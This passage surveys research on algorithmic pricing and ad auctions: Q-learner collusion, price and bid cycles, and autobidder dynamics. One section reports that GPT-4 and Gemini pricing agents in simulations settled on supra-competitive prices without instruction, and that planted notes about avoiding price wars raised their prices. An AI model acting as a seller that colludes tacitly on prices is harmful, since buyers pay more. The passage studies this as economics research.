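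Their proof covers mean-based algorithms, which almost never charge a price that would have earned clearly less on average than another price against the rivals' past prices. They become stricter about this over time. With bandit feedback, they have to estimate these averages by experimenting.

The argument uses the same kind of elimination as Milgrom and Roberts's theorem. Prices that are always a mistake earn less on average than some alternative, so sellers almost stop charging them. Once that happens, the next range of prices starts to earn less on average too. When sellers choose from a list of prices, only one price or two neighbouring prices survive.

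The theorem for these markets requires every seller to use a mean-based algorithm and to have the same costs and demand. It still holds if profits include random noise and sellers enter at different times, but it gives no limit on how long convergence takes. The mean-based version of Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, keeps experimenting for so long that Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner consider it impractical.

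They therefore also tested four faster algorithms that the theorem doesn't cover, in markets with 21 possible prices and 250,000 rounds. Prices ended near the equilibrium in almost every pairing. The exception was UCB, which favours prices it has tried too little to rule out as the best. Two copies of UCB often kept prices high, although the result varied widely from run to run. The problem shrank with more than three sellers and mostly disappeared when UCB faced a different algorithm.

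Copies of a pricing algorithm can end up charging high prices because they may test the same prices at the same time. In the two-firm market, when both sellers charge p, each sells 12 − p units. Each earns 32 at a price of 4 and 36 at a price of 6, so 6 looks best. Neither finds out that it could earn more by undercutting a rival that stays at 6. Hansen, Misra and Pai reported such correlated experiments in 2021. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that prices also rise when sellers fit the wrong demand model to their sales.

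### Q-learners with a memory

In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known challenge to the competitive prediction. In their simulation, two Q-learners sold differentiated goods under logit demand and chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The competitive price was about 1.47, and joint profit was highest when both charged about 1.93. Each Q-learner chose its price based on both prices from the previous round, which had 225 possible combinations.

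Prices settled well above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. The researchers interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment that the programs had learned without communicating or being told to collude. This matters legally because US courts have generally required evidence of an agreement before punishing price-fixing.

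*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms. The average price was 1.775, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the price that maximises joint profit. About 60% of pairs settled at fixed prices, and the rest repeated a cycle of prices. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, its rival also cut in 1,013 pairs. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006 pairs, within about five rounds on average.

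### How memory changes the game

A program without memory chooses a single price, while one with memory chooses a rule that gives a price for every situation it can remember. That rule affects how much the rival gains by cutting prices.

Suppose each firm in the two-firm market charges 6 if both charged 6 in the last round, and 4 otherwise. A firm that cuts its price to 4.50 earns 40.50 instead of 36 in that round, but 32 instead of 36 in every later round. Calvano's programs valued each round's profit at 95% of the previous round's, so the later losses are worth 76 today, against a gain of 4.50. Neither firm gains by cutting its price, so these two rules form an equilibrium even though a price of 6 is not an equilibrium of the single round. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) gives the general condition that, at every point, the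 gain from deviating must not exceed the loss from the punishment that follows.

Memory also breaks the complementarity that the convergence theorem relies on. Consider three rules that a rival could use, each of which sets prices at least as high as the one before:

| Rival's rule | Firm's best price, if both charged 6 last round |
| --- | --- |
| Always charge 4 | 4 |
| Charge 6 if both charged 6 last round, otherwise 4 | 6 |
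| Always charge 6 | 4.50 |

As the rival's rule moves up, the best price first rises and then falls. The rules are therefore neither complements nor substitutes, although the prices in each round are complements.

When the game is repeated, the equilibrium is also no longer unique. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, point to the folk theorem, a classic result that sufficiently patient firms in a repeated game can sustain a wide range of outcomes as equilibria. An analyst who classified only the single round would predict a price of 4 and miss the other equilibria.

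### Learned punishment or failed exploration?

High prices can arise even without the memory that makes punishment possible. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied Q-learners that had no memory of past prices and maximized only the current round's profit. Prices stayed high under asynchronous updating, in which a program revises its estimate of what a price earns only for the price it has just charged. They fell to the competitive level under synchronous updating, in which a program also works out what every other price would have earned and revises all its estimates. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) recounts that prices also fell substantially when the programs were given only the information that demand falls as price rises. The market was the same throughout, so the differences in price came from the agents' design.

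*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how partial updating can keep prices high. Suppose the firms in the two-firm market can charge only 6 or 4. Each earns 36 if both charge 6 and 32 if both charge 4. If they charge different prices, the firm charging 4 earns 40 and the firm charging 6 earns 24.

Both programs start at a price of 6, try 4, find that it can earn 40, and switch to it at about the same time. Each now earns 32, so its estimate for 4 falls towards 32. Its estimate for 6 is still close to 36 because it has hardly charged 6 since the switch, so the program goes back to 6. A program that updated both estimates would have learned that 6 earns only 24 against a rival charging 4. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this effect disappears when the program updates all its estimates at the same speed. They also find that the programs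 don't settle, but keep alternating between periods of high and low prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether Calvano's Q-learners, which do have a memory, were really deterring price cuts. They stopped the programs from learning and examined the resulting rules.

- When one program raised its price to the level that maximises joint profit, its rival responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this pattern.
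- In 914 pairs, play returned to the same prices from every possible starting situation. The recovery after a price cut is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate return to cooperation.
- The price cut in the original test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best available deviation raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average.
- When programs from different pairs played each other, the price premium over the competitive level fell by 80%.

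The third result is the most damaging to the punishment account, because a punishment that leaves a profitable way to cheat doesn't explain why nobody cheats. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs never tried the profitable deviations. However, their training, unlike the original, restarted from random prices every 10,000 steps, which could have taught the programs to return to their settled prices from any starting point. They also tested five pairs trained without restarts.

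Some evidence also supports Calvano and colleagues. About half of their original runs ended in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, at least for the situations that arose. In later work they argued that the collusion was genuine, partly because it depended on how much the programs valued future profits, as real collusion should. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners adopt a rule that punishes any deviation forever.

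Sivachandran and Paleja penalised Q-learners for acting differently after a rival's deviation, and collusion fell substantially in both price-setting and quantity-setting markets. This suggests that reacting to the past helps to keep prices high. But their method also steered the learners towards the competitive equilibrium, so the penalty may explain only part of the fall.

High prices may not even require threats or poor learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) analyse a seller that commits to a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. A second seller then chooses its pricing to do well against that algorithm. Both sellers provably earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue, even if the second draws its prices at random and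 never reacts to anything.

To see how, suppose a buyer will pay up to 1 and picks the cheaper seller, and production is free. The second seller randomizes its price so that the first seller, if it charges p, makes the sale with probability 0.37/p. The first seller then earns 0.37 on average at any price from 0.37 to just under 1, so it has no reason to undercut, and a slight change in the probabilities would make the highest price its best choice. If it charges just under 1, the second seller also earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays 0.74 on average. Yet Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices would converge to the competitive level if both sellers used mean-based no-regret algorithms. Replacing one of two stable, competitive algorithms can therefore be enough to produce high prices.

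### Language models as sellers

Q-learning takes too long to be practical in a live market, as *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes, although 27% of companies that supply repricing software report that their algorithms are self-learning. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of GPT-4 in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Each agent saw its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, and it could leave notes for itself. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The prompt didn't suggest cooperating or mention that the rival was a program.

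Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and nearly the maximum joint profit. The main results also held with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Sentences about undercutting led to lower prices.

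The agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase. This fits a punishment scheme, but it also fits ordinary best responses when prices are strategic complements. The price level and the planted notes are better evidence that these agents were doing something other than ordinary best responding.

What an agent can see may matter as much as its instructions. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw the full price history charged about the monopoly price for differentiated goods. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the history with a summary roughly halved the premium over the competitive price. When both changes were made and the agent chose a probability for each price once every 50 rounds, the premium fell to 13% of the monopoly premium. Asking for probabilities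 made no difference if the agent still saw the full history. Each version had only five runs, and the runs varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### Identical goods and price cycles

If two sellers offer identical goods, the cheaper one gets every customer, and prices are no longer complements in the strict sense. Suppose ten buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 10, production is free, and prices are whole numbers from 1 to 10. If the rival charges 4, a seller earns nothing at either 5 or 6. If the rival charges 5, a seller who also charges 5 gets half the buyers and earns 25, while one who charges 6 earns nothing. So when the rival raises its price from 4 to 5, the gain from charging 6 instead of 5 falls from 0 to −25, which means the game isn't supermodular.

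Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner prove that mean-based learners still end up at or next to the competitive price, because eliminating dominated prices doesn't require strategic complements. Whatever the rival did, a seller that usually charged 9 and occasionally charged 1 would earn more on average than one that always charged 10. That rules out 10, a similar mixture then rules out 9, and eventually only 1 and 2 are left. In this market, we can predict a stable price without knowing whether prices are strategic complements or substitutes.

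Sellers that look ahead may never settle on a price. In 1988 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analysed two sellers that take turns changing their prices. Suppose both charge 1 and each earns 5 per round. If one jumps to 10, it sells nothing that round. The other moves to 9 and takes all the customers in the next round, and then the first undercuts it at 8 and earns 80. The first seller has given up 10 over two rounds to earn 80 in the third. The best response to the lowest price is now the highest price, so best responses no longer rise with the rival's price at the bottom of the range. After the jump, prices fall step by step until someone jumps again. Maskin and Tirole showed that such cycles can be an equilibrium, but so can a steady high price.

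In 2021, Timo Klein found both high prices and price cycles among Q-learners that took turns setting prices. According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the early experiments, these programs learned to respond to the competitor's current price. Conjeaud describes their long-run behaviour as uneven price cycles in which customers move back and forth between the sellers.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested seven standard algorithms in pairs selling identical goods. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't involve UCB were pricing at the competitive level. Pairs that could work out what every price would have earned reached that level within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that couldn't typically took about 600,000. Prices can therefore stay above the competitive level for a long time even in a market that eventually reaches it.

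Language models behaved less predictably in the same market. The table shows single runs of 300 rounds with Gemini 3 Flash. Full-history agents set one price each round, while summary agents saw a shortened history and gave a probability for each price. Prices up to 0.126 count as competitive when there are two sellers, and the limit falls to 0.113 when there are more. Sellers could charge at most 0.36.

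| Sellers | Average price paid in the last 100 rounds | Path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One full-history and one summary agent | 0.356 | Stayed near the ceiling |
| The same, with the rival's price hidden from the summary agent | 0.26 | Repeatedly fell and jumped back |
| Three full-history agents | 0.26 | Repeatedly fell and jumped back |
| Four full-history agents | 0.36 | At the ceiling from round 74 |
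| Three agents of mixed types | 0.112 to 0.118 | Ended near the competitive level |

In the cycles, one agent kept restoring a high price and others undercut it, much as in Maskin and Tirole's theory. Prices weren't reliably lower with more sellers, but each market was run only once, so the results can't show how often each price path occurs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most studies of algorithmic collusion cover only two sellers, while theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows.

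### Choosing how fast to learn

Firms choose their pricing software, so their environment can influence its design. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms that each choose a learning speed for their algorithm before it starts. Each algorithm charges a high or a low price and gradually shifts probability towards whichever earns more. A firm earns R if both prices are high, P if both are low, T if it undercuts a high-price rival, and S if its rival undercuts it.

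The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, so the low price always earns more. Both algorithms eventually reach it at any learning speed. The firms care about their profits along the way and discount later ones.

A firm that cuts its price gains T − R against a high-price rival and P − S against a low-price one. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues call prices strategic substitutes if T − R is at least P − S, and complements otherwise. When prices are substitutes, a firm whose price falls quickly makes a price cut less tempting for its rival. The rival then keeps its price high for longer, which benefits the faster firm. Each firm therefore always wants a faster algorithm, and there is no equilibrium unless something limits speed.

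Under complements, a firm that cuts its price quickly hurts itself by giving its rival more reason to follow. In the paper's example, T, R, P and S are 9, 8, −1 and −3, so cutting the price gains a firm 1 against a high-price rival and 2 against a low-price one. If both algorithms start with a 90% chance of charging the high price and the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm does best with a learning rate of about 0.908. The rates are in equilibrium when both are about 0.479.

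In their equations, the high price takes 2.5 units of time to disappear when both rates are 0.479, compared with 1.2 when both are 1. Each firm's discounted average profit is then about 4.3 instead of 2.5. Charging the low price throughout would give −1.

Complementarity alone doesn't guarantee slow algorithms. A low-price firm must also lose enough when its rival switches to the low price, and the proof covers only some starting points. Still, the sign helps to predict agent design here. The result also points to a possible danger under substitutes. This model has no overshooting, but fast adjustment causes the growing swings in the cobweb and quantity-setting markets.

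Conjeaud studied a different choice, how often each firm's Q-learner experiments, and proved that in every equilibrium both firms earn more than in the competitive outcome. The proof covers some prisoner's dilemmas with strategic complements and some with strategic substitutes. In simulations, firms chose more experimentation than was best for their joint profit, because a program that experiments more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable. Competition in choosing experimentation rates reduced collusion but did not eliminate it.

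### A stable price can still be a high one

Customers can be better off when the price doesn't settle. In the two-seller runs with Gemini 3 Flash, buyers paid 0.356 when the price was nearly constant and 0.26 when it cycled, so a regulator that looked only for erratic prices would have investigated the sellers who charged less.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. A study by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found that margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations after both adopted pricing software. Margins didn't rise when only one of the two adopted it, and prices didn't change at stations without a local competitor. This suggests that the increase came from how the programs interacted, rather than from each one finding a better price on its own. But the margins don't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts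 or had failed to discover that cuts would be profitable.

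## What do advertising auctions show?

When search engines first auctioned advertising, winners paid what they had bid, and bids repeatedly rose and crashed. Search engines then began charging each winner the next-highest bid, which removed the main reason for those cycles. But in models of the software that now bids for many advertisers, charging the next-highest bid can produce lasting cycles and chaos, while making winners pay their own bids leads to stable bidding. So neither the payment rule nor the sign of the feedback between two bidders is enough by itself to predict stability.

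### Outbidding by a cent

In 1997 a company later called Overture began to auction advertising links next to search results. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz describe the auction in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*. Advertisers bid an amount per click for each keyword. The highest bidder got the top link, the next highest got the second, and so on. Whenever a user clicked on a link, the advertiser paid its own bid, which it could change at any time.

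*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) gives an example in which a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another, and the minimum bid is 5 cents. If the first advertiser bids 60 cents, the second bids 61 to get the top link. The first can't beat that without losing money, and any bid will get it the second link, so it drops to 5 cents. The second then drops to 6 cents, which is enough to keep the top link. The first bids 7, the second bids 8, and the bids keep climbing until the first drops back to 5 cents, so a graph of the bids has a sawtooth shape.

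Over part of the range, a bidder's best response to a higher rival bid is to bid one cent more than the rival, so bids are strategic complements with a slope of 1. Beyond some point, the best response falls to the minimum bid. Complementarity makes the bids climb, and the drop makes them cycle instead of rising indefinitely. Maskin and Tirole's price cycles follow the reverse pattern, in which prices fall gradually and then jump.

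Bidding software made bids peak higher in each cycle than exact best responses would have. Edelman and Ostrovsky use an industry estimate that an ad in second place is 77.7% as likely to attract a click as one at the top. For the first advertiser, the second link at 5 cents is then about as good as the top link at 17 cents. It should stop competing for the top link at that point, and the cycle would peak at 18 cents. But Overture offered its advertisers software that kept raising a bid, a cent at a time, until it reached the advertiser's stated maximum.

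Edelman and Ostrovsky examined every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets between June 2002 and June 2003. They found the sawtooth for most keywords, most of the time. As a result, the advertiser who valued the top link most held it only about half the time, or less if more than two advertisers competed for it.

The effect on Overture's revenue is less clear. If there is only one link and the bid is at each level between 5 and 60 cents for an equal amount of time, the average price is 32.5 cents, while an auction that charged the second-highest bid would bring in 60 cents. To estimate the actual loss, Edelman and Ostrovsky treated each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value it placed on a click. They calculated revenue under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders, so bidders have no reason to misstate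 their values.

| Keywords | VCG revenue as a share of actual revenue, average by keyword | Average by click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| With at least ten bidders on average | 1.07 | 1.09 |

The VCG auction would have raised revenue for popular keywords by 7% to 9% but lowered it for most others. These estimates are lower bounds, since some advertisers may never have bid as much as a click was worth to them. Edelman and Ostrovsky consider the popular keywords more relevant because competition was growing. Still, the data are much better evidence that bids cycled than that the cycles reduced Overture's revenue.

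The cycle could stop if one advertiser adjusted its bids faster than the others, but the search engine would earn less. Edelman and colleagues describe three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2 and compete for two links. Suppose the first has software that reacts almost instantly, while the others can change their bids only once a day. If the third bids $2, the second should bid $2.01, because the software would immediately outbid anything higher. The first then pays $2.02. Bids are stable, but the search engine earns at most $2.02 per click, even if clicks become far more valuable to the first two advertisers.

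### Paying the next bid

In February 2002 Google introduced an auction in which each winner pays the bid below its own, plus a cent. Overture later switched to the same rule. The top advertiser no longer gains by cutting its bid to a cent above the next one, because it already pays that amount. Its best response therefore stays the same over a wide range of rival bids, which removes the feedback that caused the sawtooth.

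In the example with three advertisers, suppose the top link gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. If all three bid their true values, the winners pay about $4 and $2 per click, and no advertiser can gain by changing its bid. But truthful bidding isn't always an equilibrium under this rule. If the second link got 180 clicks an hour, the first advertiser would earn $1,440 an hour there and only $1,200 at the top, so it would do better to bid less than $4.

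Bidders kept reacting to one another after the change. In March and April 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes on Google and on Yahoo, which had bought Overture. On both sites, the median time an ad stayed at the top was 14 minutes. On Yahoo, two websites kept replacing each other at the top for "mesothelioma", usually within 21 minutes, while one advertiser held the top place for "car rent" throughout.

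Edelman and Ostrovsky couldn't see the bids, so they couldn't confirm that these changes came from bidding cycles. Edelman and colleagues also cite Hal Varian's finding that equilibrium theory described prices in Google's auctions reasonably well. Two advertisers with nearly equal bids could keep swapping places without moving prices far from equilibrium.

### Q-learners that bid low

In 2019 Google switched its display advertising auctions from a second-price rule, under which the winner pays the second-highest bid, to a first-price rule, under which the winner pays its own bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, compared the two rules using two Q-learners with no memory of past auctions. The item was worth 1 to each learner, and each chose from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. Each of the 1,000 runs consisted of a million auctions.

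In the Nash equilibrium, both bidders bid 0.95 under either rule. The second-price learners always ended up bidding this amount, but under the first-price rule, the seller's average revenue at the end was only 0.24. In a longer simulation where the first-price learners never stopped experimenting, they kept moving between several pairs of low bids.

The difference comes from what a learner gains by slightly outbidding its rival. Suppose both bid 0.20 under the first-price rule. If one learner tries higher bids, it finds that 0.25 is the most profitable, and eventually the other moves to 0.25 too. Each now wins as often as before but pays more, so both learners lower their estimates of the profit from bidding 0.25 and gradually return to 0.20. Under the second-price rule, a learner that outbids its rival pays the same whether it bids 0.25 or 0.95. It has no reason to prefer the lower bid,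 so bids tend to rise and not fall back.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. The difference between the rules barely changed when the learners could try only neighbouring bids. When bids started at 0.40 in both kinds of auction, they climbed back to equilibrium under the second-price rule but stayed low under the first-price rule. Adding an artificial pull towards low bids led to low bids under the second-price rule too, which supports the explanation.

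Giving the learners more information can remove the problem, as it did for the Q-learners that set prices. When learners in first-price auctions could see the highest competing bid after each auction, they could update their estimates for every bid, and bids rose to near the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this kind of information when it switched to first-price auctions.

The feedback bidders receive can also determine whether bids cycle. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) simulated bidding in 10,000 auctions sampled from an advertising exchange's records. Under two feedback policies, bids converged more than 99% of the time and never cycled. Feedback based on VCG prices led to cycles in over 8% of auctions with three bidders, though cycles were much rarer with more bidders.

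*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids also depend on the learners' initial estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set very high to encourage early experimentation. The first-price rule therefore allows Q-learners to bid low but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### One multiplier for every bid

Many advertisers now use an autobidder, software that bids for them subject to a spending or return target. An advertiser might ask for as many sales as possible at no more than $2 of advertising per sale. If we value each sale at $2, this means the advertiser's total payments must not exceed the total value of the ads it wins.

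In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) study autobidders that multiply their estimate of each ad's value by the same number to set their bids. Suppose an autobidder tries to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than its ads are worth. With a multiplier of 1, it bids exactly what each ad is worth and pays 7 for two ads worth 8 in total. If it raises its multiplier to 7/6, it also wins a third ad, worth 7, for 8, so it has paid 15 for ads worth 15. A bidder maximising profit would refuse the third ad, but this autobidder should buy it because the total value is higher and the target is still met.

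The autobidder finds its multiplier by trial and error. It raises the multiplier while it pays less than the total value of its ads and lowers it while it pays more. In the model, the multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack, which is the total value minus the payment. As long as the multiplier stays within bounds, the autobidder meets its target on average in the long run, even if the multiplier never settles. An advertiser that checks only its average return could therefore miss a cycle.

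Under the second-price rule, multipliers are usually strategic substitutes. When a rival raises its multiplier, it bids more for the ads I win, so I pay more for them. This reduces my slack, so I have to lower my multiplier.

But losing an ad to a rival can also make an autobidder bid more aggressively, as strategic complements would, if it was overpaying for that ad. Suppose a rival outbids the autobidder in the example for the third ad, which it was buying for 8 although the ad was worth only 7. The autobidder goes back to paying 7 in total for ads worth 8, so it has slack again and its multiplier starts to rise. An analyst therefore can't be sure of the sign of the effect without knowing which ads are close to going to a different bidder.

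### Two bidders settle, three can cycle

Suppose two autobidders compete for two ads, and each values its favourite at 2 and the other's favourite at 1. While each wins its favourite, bidder 1 pays bidder 2's bid on that ad, which equals bidder 2's multiplier. Bidder 1's slack is therefore 2 minus bidder 2's multiplier, and vice versa. If both multipliers are 2, both slacks are zero and neither multiplier changes.

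This balance is fragile. If bidder 1's multiplier is 2.1 and bidder 2's is 1.9, bidder 1 has slack of 0.1 and bidder 2 is overspending by 0.1, so the gap between their multipliers widens until they settle at about 2 and 1. Bidder 1 can then buy both ads for 3, exactly what they are worth to it. The ads bring a total value of 3, compared with 4 if each bidder had won its favourite. A small initial difference in multipliers therefore determines which of two otherwise identical autobidders gets nearly everything, as can happen in other two-player games of strong substitutes.

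Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two bidders always converge to an equilibrium if each ad is a tiny part of the market and the multipliers stay bounded. Two multipliers trace a path in a plane, where a smooth path that never settles would typically approach a closed loop. The area inside such a loop would have to stay the same as the bidders adjust. No loop can exist because each bidder's slack falls as its own multiplier rises above 1, which makes any patch of starting points shrink in area.

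With three bidders, the proof no longer works, and neither does the conclusion. Paes Leme and colleagues arranged three bidders in a ring:

| | Ad 1 | Ad 2 | Ad 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to bidder 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to bidder 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Value to bidder 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

As long as each bidder wins the ad it values at 2, bidder 1 sets the price that bidder 2 pays, bidder 2 sets the price for bidder 3, and bidder 3 sets the price for bidder 1. Multipliers of 2 are again an equilibrium. The next table shows what happens if bidder 1's multiplier starts slightly above 2. One unit of time is how long a slack of 1 takes to raise a multiplier by 1.

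| Time | Bidder 1's multiplier | Bidder 2's multiplier | Bidder 3's multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 1.90 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 1.86 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 2.37 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 2.80 | 1.50 |

Bidder 1's high multiplier makes bidder 2 overspend and cut its own multiplier. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its multiplier, which makes bidder 1 overspend and cut back. Bidder 2 can then raise its multiplier again, and the sequence repeats with raises and cuts swapped. Bidder 1 has the highest multiplier first, then bidder 3, then bidder 2, and the swings get larger.

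They can't grow forever. Just after time 5, bidder 2 takes ad 3 from bidder 3 and pays nearly three times what the ad is worth to it, so its multiplier starts to fall. To avoid complications from tied bids, Paes Leme and colleagues also simulated a version with random values in which each bidder still valued one ad about twice as much as the other. Paths from different random starting points all joined the same repeating cycle.

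### The rule of loops

In these rings, each bidder pushes the next one's multiplier down, and we can predict the result by following a change all the way round. With four bidders, a rise in the first multiplier lowers the second, raises the third, lowers the fourth and raises the first further. The change reinforces itself, so there are two stable states, in which high and low multipliers alternate around the ring. With five bidders, a rise in the first multiplier comes back to lower it. That fall then goes round and comes back as a rise, so the multipliers cycle.

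Multiplying the signs around a ring, with each downward push counted as −1, gives +1 if the number of downward pushes is even and −1 if it is odd. In simulations by Paes Leme and colleagues, four bidders settled into the alternating pattern and five kept cycling. More complicated arrangements of nine bidders, built from three rings of three, produced paths that never exactly repeated.

Neighbouring bidders' multipliers are substitutes in all these rings, so which rings will settle can be predicted from the sign of the whole loop, but not from the sign between neighbours. The loop's sign also explains why reversing some bidders' scales can turn all the links into complements in an even ring but not in an odd one.

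Biologists found the same rule for genes, which can switch one another on and off. *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007) describes two conjectures René Thomas made in 1981: a system with several steady states must contain a loop whose signs multiply to plus, and a system with stable oscillations must contain a loop whose signs multiply to minus. *Graphic requirements for multistationarity* gives a precise form of the first conjecture for systems that change continuously.

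In *Negative circuits and sustained oscillations in asynchronous automata networks*, Richard (2009) proved the second rule for networks in which each element has finitely many levels and only one element changes at a time. If such a network has no negative loop, it has at least one equilibrium, and some order of moves leads to an equilibrium from any starting point. This applies to games of strategic complements, since loops made only of positive links are always positive. Neary's six agents could cycle under complements, but only when they all moved at once, so they do not contradict this result.

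Thomas's rules give only necessary conditions, so a negative loop makes lasting cycles possible but doesn't guarantee them. *Mathematical approaches to differentiation and gene regulation* makes the same point about positive loops, whose effect depends on the strength of the interactions. If three bidders all compete with one another, each pair forms a positive loop and the three together form a negative one, so the rules allow either several stable states or a cycle. The signs of the interactions are most informative in sparse markets, where few loops overlap.

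*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) notes that proving a market has an equilibrium doesn't show that autobidders will converge to it. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (Huang, Liu and Yan, 2026) proves that finding an exact equilibrium for return-target bidders in second-price auctions is among the hardest problems in a class that includes finding exact equilibria of three-player games. This is true even if at most two bidders want each ad and each bidder wants at most four ads. We therefore have little reason to expect software that adjusts one number by trial and error to find an equilibrium quickly in every market.

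Paes Leme and colleagues also showed that markets of autobidders can act as logic circuits, with high and low multipliers standing for true and false. One such market represents three statements in a loop, each true exactly when the next is false. No combination of true and false meets all three conditions, so the multipliers keep cycling, as they do in the ring of three bidders.

### From cycles to chaos

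Unlike regular cycles, chaotic paths are unpredictable. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that autobidders can produce chaos in two different ways.

The first uses multipliers that change continuously, as in the rings. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that autobidders can imitate a broad class of systems as closely as desired. One is Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour.

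The main obstacle was that the circuit needs some variables to push others up, while autobidders mostly push one another down. Adding an extra bidder whose multiplier stays close to 3 minus the first bidder's solves this. When the first bidder's multiplier rises, the extra bidder's falls, and a third bidder that competes with the extra bidder can raise its own. The two negative effects combine into a positive one, so bidders that are all direct substitutes can still act as indirect complements.

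Anagnostides and colleagues then checked numerically that the imitation was chaotic too. Small differences between paths grew at a rate that would double them about every five units of time. This chaos doesn't depend on large adjustment steps, but it requires a specially designed set of ads and minimum prices. The result shows that chaos is possible but doesn't show that it is common in real advertising markets.

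The second way requires bidders to adjust in separate rounds and by large steps. Suppose the two bidders who each value one ad at 2 and the other at 1 start with the same multiplier. In each round, both scale their multiplier by a factor of e^(step size × slack), where slack is 2 minus the current multiplier. With a step size of 0.9, the multipliers settle at 2, and with 1.1 they alternate between two values. With 1.5, they go from 1 to 4.48, 0.11, 1.85 and 2.32, without settling into a simple pattern. The proof of chaos covers step sizes above about 1.6.

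This example is easy to stabilise, at least partly. These autobidders have no reason to bid less than an ad's value, and if their software never lets the multiplier fall below 1, their multipliers just alternate between two values. The proof also assumes that both bidders start with the same multiplier.

A single autobidder can also be chaotic if it faces certain minimum prices and takes large enough steps. It overshoots its own target, much as drivers do when they react too strongly in choosing between two roads. Because it has no rivals, the sign of strategic feedback can't be the cause. In simulations of this case, chaos reduced both the average value of the ads won and the seller's average revenue well below their equilibrium levels, whereas it left those averages unchanged in the two-bidder example.

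### Why paying your own bid now stabilises bidding

Under the first-price rule, an autobidder with a return target pays its multiplier times the value of every ad it wins. With a multiplier of 1.2, it pays 1.20 for each 1 of value, whatever its rivals bid. It misses its target at any multiplier above 1, so it keeps lowering the multiplier until it reaches 1. Rivals affect how many ads it wins, and so how fast it adjusts, but not its final multiplier.

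Paes Leme and colleagues proved that all multipliers converge to 1 under this rule in any market where each ad is a tiny part of the whole, regardless of how many bidders there are or how they are connected. The rule of loops doesn't apply in these markets because rivals no longer affect the multiplier that a bidder is aiming for.

Overture's advertisers also paid their own bids, but they wanted each position as cheaply as possible. Whenever an advertiser's bid was more than a cent above the next one, it had a reason to cut it. An autobidder with a return target has no reason to save money once it meets the target, so it doesn't make those cuts. The effect of each payment rule depends on what the bidders want and how they adjust:

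| Bidders | Winners pay their own bid | Winners pay the next-highest bid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overture's advertisers | Bids cycled | Less reason to cycle, but rankings still changed often |
| Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners | Bids stayed low and could keep moving | Bids settled at the equilibrium |
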